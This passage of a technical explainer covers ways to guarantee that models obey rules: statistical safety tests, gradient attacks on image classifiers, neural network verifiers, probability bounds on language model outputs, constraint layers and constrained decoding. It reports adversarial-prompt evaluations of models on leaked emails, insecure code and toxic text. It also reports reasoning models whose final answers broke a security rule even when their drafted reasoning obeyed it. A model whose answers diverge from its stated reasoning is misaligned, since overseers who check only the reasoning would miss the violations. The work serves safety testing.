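The cost model is especially suspect because the main experiment sets the cost limit at zero, but the model's training loss doesn't place the boundary between harmless and harmful answers there. HC-RLHF trains the cost model only on comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on differences between scores. It leaves out the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

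The limit also applies only to the average cost, so a model can meet it even if the cost model rates some of its answers as clearly harmful.

To check the theorem in practice, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model 30 times on samples of 1,000 prompts, allowing a 10% chance of failure. Every candidate passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate set. By the 3/n formula, 30 successes support a failure rate below about 10%, which barely meets the 10% allowance. The samples also came from the same pool of data, so the runs were not independent. Because the test never rejected a candidate, the experiment does not show that it catches bad ones.

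A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF produced a model that met the limit when it was set at 0, −4 or −7, but only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12. Each method had a single run at each limit, so this is weak evidence at best. When another language model compared answers to 100 prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 of them and Safe RLHF's on 29, with ties on the rest.

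### The same test after training with a rule loss

The proof holds for any training method in step 2. It requires only that the safety set had no influence on the candidate and that the upper bound is valid. A developer could train the tagging model with the semantic loss, run it on 3,000 held-out documents, and return it only if the checking program finds no violations. The chance of returning a model with a violation rate of 0.1% or more would then be at most 5%. The guarantee would be the same with preference fine-tuning or no rule training at all. For a rule that a program can check, this guarantee is also easier to interpret than HC-RLHF's, because it limits the violation rate instead of an average learned cost.

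For this version, the developer should replace the t-test with the exact calculation behind 3/n. Suppose each violation counts as 1, every other output counts as 0, and the test finds no violations in 4,000 documents. The standard deviation is then zero, so the t-test's upper bound is also zero, which would mean the model never breaks the rule. The exact bound at the same 90% confidence is 0.058%.

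Training with a rule loss or a reward can help a model pass the test by bringing its violation rate well below the required 0.1%. With 3,000 documents and no violations allowed, a model with a true rate of 0.05% meets the requirement but passes only 22% of the time. At 0.01% it passes 74% of the time, and at 0.001% it passes 97%. If the model fails, the developer needs fresh documents for the next attempt, because retraining until the old ones show no violations would amount to training on them.

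### Searching for a violation with gradients

Random tests often miss violations that occupy a tiny part of the input space. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues tested image classifiers trained without a rule loss. The rule required the classifiers to keep clothing and footwear separate even when every pixel of a test image could change by up to 0.1. The classifiers satisfied the rule on 99.9% of randomly altered images, but a gradient search found a violation within the 0.1 limit for 64% of the test images.

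The usual method is called projected gradient descent. Training changes the parameters to lower the rule loss, whereas the attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it:

1. Start from a random point in the allowed region around the image.
2. Calculate how a slight change in each pixel would change the rule loss.
3. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss.
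4. If a pixel has left the allowed range, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat, then restart from other random points.

Flinkow and colleagues used 20 steps and two restarts in most of their experiments, so attacking one image took about 40 gradient calculations. They chose a variant of the attack that sets its own step size, because the standard version works badly with poor settings. Text is harder to attack this way because it can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. A search has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient is only a guide to which swaps to try.

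If the attack succeeds, the developer can run the model on the altered input and confirm that the region contains a violation. If it fails, the region may be free of violations, or the search may have started in the wrong place or had no slope to follow. Suppose an input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the rule is x ≤ 0.8. DL2's loss, max(x − 0.8, 0), is zero below 0.8, so a search that starts at 0.5 finds no slope and stays there, even though 0.9 violates the rule. QLL's loss, x − 0.8, has a slope everywhere, so the same search moves past 0.8 and finds a violation.

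This makes it risky to attack a model with the same loss that trained it. Training may only have moved the model to a place where that loss is flat. Flinkow and colleagues therefore attacked each classifier twice, once with its own training loss and once with the QLL loss. The two attacks often gave very different results.

### Proving the rule for a whole region

A verifier searches for the same kind of counterexample, but it covers the whole region. The developer supplies the network, the region and a description of a violation. For "if P then not Q", a violation is an input for which the network's unbounded scores for P and Q are both above zero. The verifier either reports that no input in the region fits the description, which means the rule holds throughout the region, or returns an input that does, which means the rule fails. It can also return "unknown".

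Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). Each unit is either off, outputting 0, or on, outputting its input. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can determine whether that combination allows a violation. Marabou, the verifier Flinkow and colleagues used, combines linear programming with a solver that handles the on/off cases. A network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier must rule out most of them without examining each one.

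A verifier can check a rule using bounds. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and a score equal to their sum. The rule is that the score never exceeds 1.5.

1. Each unit has an output between 0 and 1, so the score is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the rule.
2. The verifier splits the region at x = 0. If x is 0 or more, the second unit is off and the score is at most 1.
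3. If x is 0 or less, the first unit is off and the score is again at most 1. Both halves satisfy the rule, so the proof is complete.

The first bound was loose because it allowed both units to reach 1 at once, which no input can cause. In larger networks such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the verifier has to split many more times. Faster tools compute tighter bounds on a graphics processor and split only where necessary.

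"Unknown" usually means the verifier reached its time limit. A longer run might produce a proof or a counterexample, so the result is not evidence for or against the rule. A developer who reports only the proved and disproved cases should therefore also report the time limit.

### Attacks and proofs on the same networks

The share of regions where the rule holds is at least the share that a verifier proves and at most the share that survives an attack. Flinkow and colleagues measured both, so the gap between them can be calculated.

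The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs, in percent. The MNIST rule requires the correct digit to keep the highest score when every pixel can change by up to 0.2. QLL has hardness 5. The verifier ran for up to 30 seconds per image on a random subset of the test images, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Training | Survived attack with own loss | Survived attack with QLL's loss | Proved | Unknown |
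|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clothing and footwear** | | | | |
| no rule loss | – | 35.8 ± 11.1 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 ± 2.5 |
| DL2 | 99.8 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 7.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 ± 11.8 |
| QLL | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 ± 11.7 |
| **MNIST digits** | | | | |
| no rule loss | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Gödel | 94.7 ± 1.6 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| DL2 | 70.4 ± 34.0 | 23.1 ± 20.3 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
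| QLL | 67.7 ± 4.0 | 67.8 ± 4.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |

The Gödel row is the clearest example of a weak attack making a classifier look robust. When the attack used the Gödel loss, the classifier trained with that loss looked robust on 94.7% of the images, far more than the QLL classifier. But the verifier proved the rule for none of the images and left only 0.4% undecided, so it found counterexamples for almost all of them. An attack using the QLL loss also found nearly all of those violations. The weak attack, rather than the verifier's time limit, therefore explains almost all of the gap between 94.7% and 0%.

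For DL2 on clothing and footwear, both problems contributed. The stronger attack reduced the upper limit from 99.8% to 61.8%, and the verifier ran out of time on more than a third of the images. The true share probably lies between 31% and 62%. For QLL on the same rule, the range is much narrower, 87% to 99%.

DL2's 10.4% on the digits is the mean of five training runs, and the standard deviation is twice as large. Since no result can be negative, one run must have accounted for most of the proofs. QLL's 46.0% also varied widely between runs, so a developer who trained one model with it could end up well above or below that figure.

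A property is easier to prove over a smaller region. Halving the permitted pixel change raised the share of digit images with a proof from 46.0% to 88.2% for QLL, and from 10.4% to 38.6% for DL2. The percentage of regions with a proof is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also gives their size.

The dice rule against reporting two opposite faces has the same form as the tagging rule. Accuracy was about 84% for every row here:

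| Training | Survived attack with QLL's loss | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| no rule loss | 56.5 ± 8.1 | 12.4 ± 12.1 |
| Gödel | 55.3 ± 7.1 | 12.4 ± 12.1 |
| DL2 | 65.0 ± 12.1 | 13.5 ± 16.2 |
| STL, parameter 1 | 97.6 ± 2.2 | 82.4 ± 18.9 |
| QLL, hardness 2 | 98.5 ± 2.5 | 82.9 ± 7.2 |

The Gödel classifiers had identical accuracy and proof results to the ones trained without a rule loss, so the Gödel loss seems to have had no effect on training. STL did about as well as QLL, and the two also tied at 93.4% on a looser rule for the digits. These ties are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that QLL consistently beats every other logic. No method did well when the rule was tightened to require exactly one face from each opposite pair. QLL reached 14.7%, against 6.2% with no rule loss and 3.2% with DL2.

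QLL only tended to do better across the experiments. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general bound linking the loss to satisfaction of the rule, so the verifier had to run before anyone could claim a proof. They also describe the experiments as purely demonstrative. Although the networks had two small convolutional layers and the dice test set had 68 images, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

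### The size of networks that verifiers handle

The best current overview is *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an annual competition with 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a rule, a region and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the rule in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The entrants chose the problems with verification in mind, so this success rate does not estimate the chance of proving a rule for an arbitrary network.

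The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems involved changing anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The competition's totals combine all the networks, so they don't show how many of these 18 the tools settled.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. One family of networks had up to 67 million parameters but just two inputs. The vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. To make them verifiable, the α,β-CROWN team used two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. These models classified about 60% of images correctly.

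When a model has very few inputs, a proof can cover more than small neighbourhoods. In one set of problems, the models were controllers for physical systems whose state was described by two to six numbers, and the rule had to hold everywhere in a bounded state space. A proof for such a system can cover every situation the controller is meant to handle. Images and documents have far too many inputs for this.

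Verification tools can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. Making one of the networks wider raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images both classified correctly and verified fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

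A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN as wrong, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from an early prototype called Agate. These counts include claimed violations without a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers, although the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote it in two months. Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network, but proofs are harder to check, and the organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

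Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at every step, so an input near a decision boundary could obey the rule in the proof and break it on a particular computer. The organisers fixed one software version and one type of processor for judging such cases, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't remove the discrepancy.

### What verifiers can prove about language models

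The competition's language problems concern a small classifier attached to a language model. One dataset contains questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot, and another contains medical queries. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, which the researchers reduce to 30 numbers. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters then labels the vector. For each sentence, the researchers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contains all their vectors. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. It had 20 seconds for each of the 1,080 boxes.

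A similar method could work for the tagging model, using variants of a document that names a living person. But the proof covers only the small classifier, not the network that produces the vectors, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may have a vector outside the box.

A full language model can produce many different responses to the same prompt, so the quantity to verify is the probability that a response satisfies the rule. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on this probability for one prompt. Its program builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one.

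Suppose a model must decide whether to publish a document that contains personal data, and any response starting with "publish" breaks the rule. For the first word, the model gives "withhold" a probability of 0.7, "publish" 0.2, and everything else 0.1. The program extends "withhold" and finds that the response ends there with probability 0.9, which confirms that the model obeys the rule with a probability of at least 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. It then extends "publish", which ends with probability 0.8, and confirms that the model breaks the rule with a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. After three runs of the network, the satisfaction probability must therefore lie between 63% and 100% − 16% = 84%. Further runs can only narrow this range.

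The program needs only a yes-or-no checker for complete responses, as a verifiable reward does. It labels a prompt "risky" if the upper limit on the probability of a compliant response is below a chosen threshold, "safe" if the lower limit reaches the threshold, and "open" otherwise. Wadhwa and colleagues set the threshold at 90%, so a "safe" prompt can still produce a violation up to one time in ten, which would be far too often for the tagging model.

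They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, using prompts designed to provoke violations. Each task had 300 prompts, and verification took about two minutes per prompt. For toxic text, the results for two of the models were:

| Model and method | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, BEAVER | 279 | 1 | 20 |
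| Llama 3.3 70B, random sampling | 34 | 0 | 266 |
| Qwen3 30B, BEAVER | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen3 30B, random sampling | 4 | 64 | 232 |

The sampling method also gives guaranteed bounds by adding up the exact probabilities of the different responses it has drawn. It wastes computation when it draws the same response again, and it has to generate every response from the beginning.

Each result covers a single prompt, but a random sample of prompts can extend it to the set they were drawn from. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts from a large set of adversarial ones and applied the same binomial reasoning as in an ordinary test. They found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in the email set are risky for each of the five models. This bound combines an exact calculation for each sampled prompt with a statistical claim about the whole set, so it still depends on the prompt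 distribution.

The program can also check whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. It was tested on two reasoning models that drafted code before answering. When the draft obeyed the security rule, the final answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A developer who checks only the reasoning would miss these violations.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* scores language models on rules about negation and consistency, and finds that larger models satisfy certain rules less often than smaller ones. It rescales each token's probability to estimate whether the token is an acceptable continuation, then combines the results as though they were independent. The resulting satisfaction probability is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how often their responses break a rule.

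BEAVER's bounds apply only when outputs are sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities, so they do not cover a system that always picks the most probable token. BEAVER also needs access to those probabilities, which outsiders have only for open models. Its settings left up to 1% of the probability unexplored at each step, which is too much to prove a violation rate of one in a thousand.

The greatest restriction is response length. Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses in their tests at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, roughly a sentence or two. The number of partial responses to explore grows with length and with the model's uncertainty about each token. They leave longer responses to future work.

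## Building the rule into the output

A developer can make violations impossible by changing the step that turns the model's probabilities into an output. For the tagging model, one line of code can do this by deleting Q whenever P is present. Rules with many variables need more general methods. All of these methods block forbidden outputs, but they differ in which permitted output they produce instead.

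### Removing forbidden outputs and rescaling the rest

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, describe a final network layer that gives every forbidden output a probability of exactly zero:

1. The network gives each possible output a probability.
2. The layer multiplies that probability by 1 if the output obeys the rule and by 0 if it breaks it.
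3. The layer divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

For the running example, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the sum is 0.46:

| Output | Network | After multiplying | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither tag | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.087 |
| Q only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.783 |
| P only | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.130 |
| both tags | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is the satisfaction probability from the semantic loss, and the layer computes it with the same kind of circuit. Reward-based training also approaches the values in the final column as the KL weight shrinks to zero. These values have the same drawback for documents with personal data, because the most likely output is Q alone.

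The guarantee holds whether the system samples from the final column or picks its most probable output, as long as it chooses the whole output at once. Suppose the rule is "exactly one of three tags" and each permitted output has a probability of one third. Applying a threshold of one half to each tag separately would attach none of them and break the rule.

One version of the layer multiplies a circuit for the network's probabilities by a circuit for the rule, which takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. In another, the network supplies weights for the branches of the rule's circuit. The tagging circuit first branches into "P" and "not P", and allows Q only on the "not P" branch. Every path through it ends in a permitted output, so this version needs no division.

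The layer also eases the problem with independent tags. One document was equally likely to be a memo (P only) or a notice (Q only). With the layer, setting p and q to 0.99 gives each of those options 49.7% and "neither" 0.5%. Without the layer, the same network would produce the forbidden pair, P and Q together, 98% of the time.

### The layer and the loss on the same rules

Bortolotti and colleagues trained classifiers on the 18 auto-nesy-bench tasks with either the layer or the semantic loss. For each task, both methods used the same main network and the same rule. The table gives averages over five training runs for seven of the tasks, using the reference formulas:

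| Task | Rule holds: no rule loss | Rule holds: semantic loss | Rule holds: layer | F1: no rule loss | F1: semantic loss | F1: layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shapes and colours (kand-logic) | 19% | 21% | 100% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| sudoku | 11% | 23% | 100% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| sushi rankings | 6% | 88% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| paths on a game map | 86% | 91% | 100% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
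| road users | 65% | 81% | 100% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| multiplying binary digits | 99% | 99% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| image classes (CIFAR-100) | 63% | 70% | 100% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Bortolotti and colleagues also trained with equivalent formulas written by language models. Across all these runs, the semantic loss reached only 21% to 22% on kand-logic and 23% to 42% on sudoku. They set its weight to 1 on every task, so tuning the weight might have improved the results.

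Predictions with the layer were clearly more accurate on rankings, paths and multiplication, but much less accurate on CIFAR-100. On sudoku, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

Rewriting a formula without changing its meaning leaves the semantic loss unchanged, but it can affect the layer's performance. On kand-logic, the layer's F1 was 0.70 with the reference formula and 0.62 with an equivalent one from gpt-oss-120b. Equivalent sudoku formulas, written from short task descriptions, lowered F1 by 0.23 to 0.49. A likely reason is that the compiled formula determines how many weights the layer can adjust.

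The layer outperformed the semantic loss more consistently in the 2022 experiments. On the small path-finding task that Xu and colleagues introduced, the semantic loss gave valid paths for 75.2% of test examples and exactly the right path for 28.5%, compared with 100% and 37.6% for the layer. Adding a loss term that rewards confident predictions raised the semantic loss's validity rate to 91.6% but did not guarantee valid paths. On larger game maps, the layer found the exact path for 78.2% of examples, compared with 59.4% for the semantic loss.

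### Clamping numbers or computing them

Some rules concern numbers. For example, a flight's departure time must equal its scheduled time plus its delay, and a taxi's drop-off must come after its pick-up. Upreti and Belle study such rules in LTN-GANs, which generate synthetic records. A generator network produces records from random numbers, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained both to fool the discriminator and to lower a rule loss.

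A rule loss cannot make an exact identity such as "departure time equals scheduled time plus delay" hold. If the generator produces these three quantities as separate continuous values, the combinations that satisfy the identity form a surface with no volume, so the chance of landing exactly on it is zero. Training can shrink the error, but Upreti and Belle prove that no satisfaction loss can raise the probability of exact agreement above zero.

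Orderings can fail for a different reason. An LTN-GAN scores "b is greater than a" with the truth value

t = 1/(1 + e^(−(b − a)/s))

where s sets how quickly the score changes and has to be about the size of typical real gaps. The slope is t(1 − t)/s, which is 0.25/s when a and b are equal but only about 0.00005/s when b is too low by 10s. A sample far from the boundary therefore gives almost no training signal.

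Upreti and Belle measure this problem with a ratio, R. R is the largest standard deviation among the values in the rule, divided by the standard deviation of the gap between them. In one dataset of molecules, two energies must be in a fixed order, but the gap between them varies about 100,000 times less than the energies do. If the generator has matched each energy's distribution but not how the two vary together, only about one sample in R gets a useful signal. The best of three ways of using the truth score satisfied 58% of the orderings in this dataset, compared with 49% for a generator with no rule.

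A constraint layer can guarantee the ordering by clamping:

1. Process the variables in a fixed order.
2. For each variable, compute the lowest and highest permitted values from the variables already set.
3. If the generated value lies outside this range, move it to the nearest limit.

If the pick-up is at 10:00 and the generated drop-off is at 9:50, the layer moves the drop-off to 10:00 or an instant later. This makes the record valid, but the trip takes little or no time. On three chemistry datasets, clamping values this way made every record valid but left nearly every gap at its limit. The usual statistics for each variable still looked normal.

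Upreti and Belle instead compute the constrained variable from the others. In logic, a symbol that returns a value is a function symbol, so they call the method function-symbol grounding. The generator produces the pick-up time and a free number z, and the program sets

drop-off = pick-up + ln(1 + e^z)

The added term is always positive. If time is in minutes, z = 15 gives a trip of 15 minutes and z = −3 gives one of about three seconds. For the flight, the program adds the delay to the scheduled time, so the identity always holds. The discriminator receives z directly, so it can compare generated and real durations however small they are relative to the times.

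The paper compares the generated gaps with real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Clamping gave about 1.00 on the three chemistry datasets and 0.57 on taxi trips. Computing the variables gave 0.04 to 0.10 on all four datasets, again with every record valid.

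Clamping works better when many gaps have the same value, as with whole-number counts, because the smooth formula spreads those values out. On an existing benchmark of six datasets, computing every constrained variable did worse than clamping on five. A hybrid that chose a method for each variable beat clamping on three and tied on the other three.

The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so a very small positive gap can disappear. A developer may need a more precise format to keep a strict ordering.

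### Projecting several numbers at once

Function-symbol grounding and clamping handle one variable at a time. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) instead moves all the values together to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint. If the tagging system requires p + q ≤ 1, the nearest permitted point to (0.6, 0.9) is (0.35, 0.65), so thresholding attaches only Q.

Like QLL's version of "if", this constraint is stricter than the original rule. The exact rule for thresholded tags is that at least one of p and q must be at most 0.5. The points that satisfy this rule form an L-shaped region, but Πnet requires a convex region, in which every point on a straight line between two permitted points is also permitted. Under the exact rule, (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) are permitted, but the point halfway between them, (0.65, 0.65), is not.

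Πnet finds the nearest point by alternating repeatedly between two sets, one for the equations and one for the upper and lower limits. After a finite number of steps, the output satisfies the equations but may still violate a limit slightly. Grontas and colleagues accept violations of up to 0.001 in their tests. If a limit must hold exactly, a developer can check the final values and return a safe default when the check fails.

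### Masking tokens in generated text

For text, the usual method is constrained decoding. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the basic procedure, which repeats for every token:

1. A program reads the text so far and finds every next token that still allows a valid completion.
2. It gives all other tokens a probability of zero, which is known as masking.
3. It rescales the remaining probabilities and chooses the next token.

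For a programming language, the program uses a parser to track open brackets and unfinished expressions. Matching the parser to the model takes some work, because one of the model's tokens may contain part of a word or several of the grammar's symbols.

If the mask is exact, every completed text obeys the grammar. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that an exact mask does not guarantee that generation will finish or that a generated program will do the right thing. For instance, a length limit may cut the text off while a bracket is still open.

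Masking also distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The model completes the text validly 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid completion | Product | Share with masking | Share among valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% | 91% |

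Both tokens can lead to valid text, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities, and the system picks A 90% of the time. After A, it has to follow one of the rare valid continuations, which may be a poor answer. To match the model's own distribution over valid texts, the system would have to multiply each token's probability by its chance of a valid completion. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking can produce a different distribution from this one, and *GrammarRL* (2026) describes the exact calculation as generally impractical.

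A system could instead generate complete texts without a mask and discard the invalid ones. This gives the right distribution, but takes about ten attempts per valid text in the example and more when valid texts are rarer.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model called SHIM to estimate the chance of a valid completion. SHIM is trained on 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar, labelled by whether the finished text is valid. It takes the parser's current state and the candidate token as input and adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens that the mask allows, so the guarantee holds even when the estimate is wrong. The full versions of SHIM cut the KL divergence from the correct distribution to about a quarter or a fifth of masking's. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, compared with up to 20 times for a method that corrects the probabilities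 by repeated sampling.

In the tagging example, the result of masking depends on which tag comes first:

| Method | Neither | P only | Q only |
|---|---|---|---|
| rescaling whole outputs | 9% | 13% | 78% |
| masking, P chosen first | 4% | 60% | 36% |
| masking, Q chosen first | 4% | 6% | 90% |

Choosing P first gives the same result as deleting Q whenever P is present. This distorts the model's probabilities, but it is the safest of the three repairs for a document with personal data. A developer who knows that wrongly publishing is worse than wrongly withholding should build that preference into the repair.

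### Training with the layer in place

A developer can add a layer or mask to a finished model, or train the model with it in place. In the second case, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the layer gives to the correct output. For the semantic probabilistic layer, this works out as:

loss through the layer = cross-entropy − semantic loss

If the correct output is "P only", the running example gives 2.81 − 0.78 = 2.04 (the last digit differs because of rounding). Because the formula subtracts the semantic loss instead of adding it, the network does not lower the loss by avoiding forbidden outputs itself, and only has to rank the permitted outputs correctly. With this label, the first step correctly raises P's score and lowers Q's, at similar rates.

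The layer gives any label that breaks the rule a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. If an office's staff had marked documents containing personal data as publishable, the office would need to correct or remove those labels before training.

*Constraint-Aware Training* (Kim, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. At each position, the training program masks the forbidden tokens, rescales the probabilities of the rest and computes cross-entropy against the correct token. Suppose the model gives tokens x, y and z probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the mask forbids z, and x is correct. Ordinary cross-entropy is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. Masking raises the probability of x to 0.5, so the constraint-aware loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The difference, 0.51, is the semantic loss for the rule "the next token is not z".

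Kim proves that minimising this loss brings the masked model as close as possible to the training data. Training this way lets the model use its capacity for choosing among permitted tokens. One theorem concerns width, the number of values from which a language model's last layer computes every token's score. Suppose each position allows at most m tokens, and these can be any m from a pool of at least 2m + 1. Constraint-aware training then needs a width of m − 1 to represent every possible set of probabilities as closely as desired, while ordinary training needs 2m.

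For example, a program may have five variable names, any two of which can be available. With a width of 1, the model could score the names 0, h, 2h, 3h and 4h. By changing h, it can give any available pair any ratio of probabilities, and the mask removes the other three names. Without the mask, the model would also have to score the available pair above the rest. Changing h can only keep the order of the scores, reverse it or make them all equal, so the second and fourth names can never both score above the other three. Ordinary training, which has no mask, needs a width of 4 to handle every pair.

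Kim tested the theorem on an artificial language with 12 of 61 names available at a time. The theorem requires widths of 11 and 24 for this language. With constraint-aware training, the gap between the loss and its best possible value fell from 0.01 at width 10 to 0.0004 at width 11. With ordinary training, the gap was still 0.18 at width 32 and 0.05 at width 64.

Needing less width probably matters little for large models, because a width of 4,096 is already enough for ordinary training with up to 2,048 permitted tokens. Needing less depth may be more useful. In another artificial language, the mask depended on the value of an arithmetic formula, so a model without the mask had to learn to evaluate the formula. Ordinary training left an excess loss of 1.1 with two layers and 0.53 with eight, while constraint-aware training stayed near 0.00003. No one yet knows whether large models trained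 on real code would show similar gains.

Reward-based fine-tuning can also use a mask during training. *GrammarRL* samples only grammatical outputs, scores each complete output, and uses the scores to update the model. Because the mask already enforces the grammar, the reward can measure whether the output is useful. Training can also make a first token like A less likely if the valid completions that follow it score badly.

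Grontas and colleagues found that training with the projection in place worked better than adding it afterwards. They trained networks to solve optimisation problems and measured how much worse the answers were than the best permitted ones. After about eight seconds of training, the average gap was 0.2% with the projection in place from the start and 2.2% with it added afterwards. More training reduced the first gap to 0.07% but did not improve the second.

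Projection replaces a network's answer with the nearest permitted one, which may not be the best permitted one. In one example, the best answer without the constraint is x + 2, and the constraint is that the answer be at most x. Projection gives x, but the best permitted answer is x − 2. A network trained with the projection can learn to output x − 2.

Training with a layer can backfire, though. Upreti and Belle found that the generator's outputs collapsed onto the limit most completely when they trained it with clamping. They suggest that clamping removes the training pressure to get small gaps right, because the layer makes the record valid anyway. In either case, the developer can't remove the layer later, since the network hasn't learned to satisfy the rule without it.

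### Limits of a built-in rule

The layer enforces whatever formula it receives, including a wrong one. Bortolotti and colleagues gave it a formula for road users that qwen3-8b had written from a short description. Every test output then broke the reference rule, and F1 fell from 0.31 to 0.03. Formulas that were too permissive usually did less damage, because the model could still learn from the labels to avoid the extra outputs. On an image task, two formulas that allowed about 19 times too many assignments lowered F1 by only 0.06 to 0.07. Every output still satisfied the reference rule, but this was a result of training, and the layer did not guarantee it.

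An overly strict formula is harder to overcome. qwen3-8b's formula for shapes and colours allowed only 2% of the valid assignments. With that formula, the layer's F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.81 for the reference formula. The semantic loss, which leaves the excluded outputs possible, scored 0.74 with the same formula, compared with 0.79 with no rule loss.

A valid output can still be wrong. On the larger game maps, about 22% of the layer's paths did not match the correct one, although their costs were close to the minimum. Building in the rule makes such errors harder to notice, because the recorded violation rate is always zero. If the developer adds the layer after training, the satisfaction probability before rescaling can serve as a warning. A value of 0.46 means the layer has discarded more than half of the model's probability, so the system could send that document to a person. If the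 model was trained with the layer in place, a low value is of little use as a warning.

The guarantee covers only what passes through the layer or mask. If a system restricts the tags but also lets the model write a free-text comment, the model can still put a person's address in the comment.

Some rules are too complex to build in exactly, and this often depends more on a rule's structure than on its size. Ahmed and colleagues' layer handled hierarchies of up to 4,130 classes, in which each class implies its parent, but much smaller rules can produce circuits too large to use. Exact masks can also be hard to compute. To fill in a sudoku one digit at a time, an exact mask must determine whether the unfinished grid still has a solution, which is NP-complete for grids of arbitrary size. A simpler mask could forbid only repeated digits, but the model may then reach a cell where no digit fits.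 The system would have to go back and change earlier digits or return no answer.
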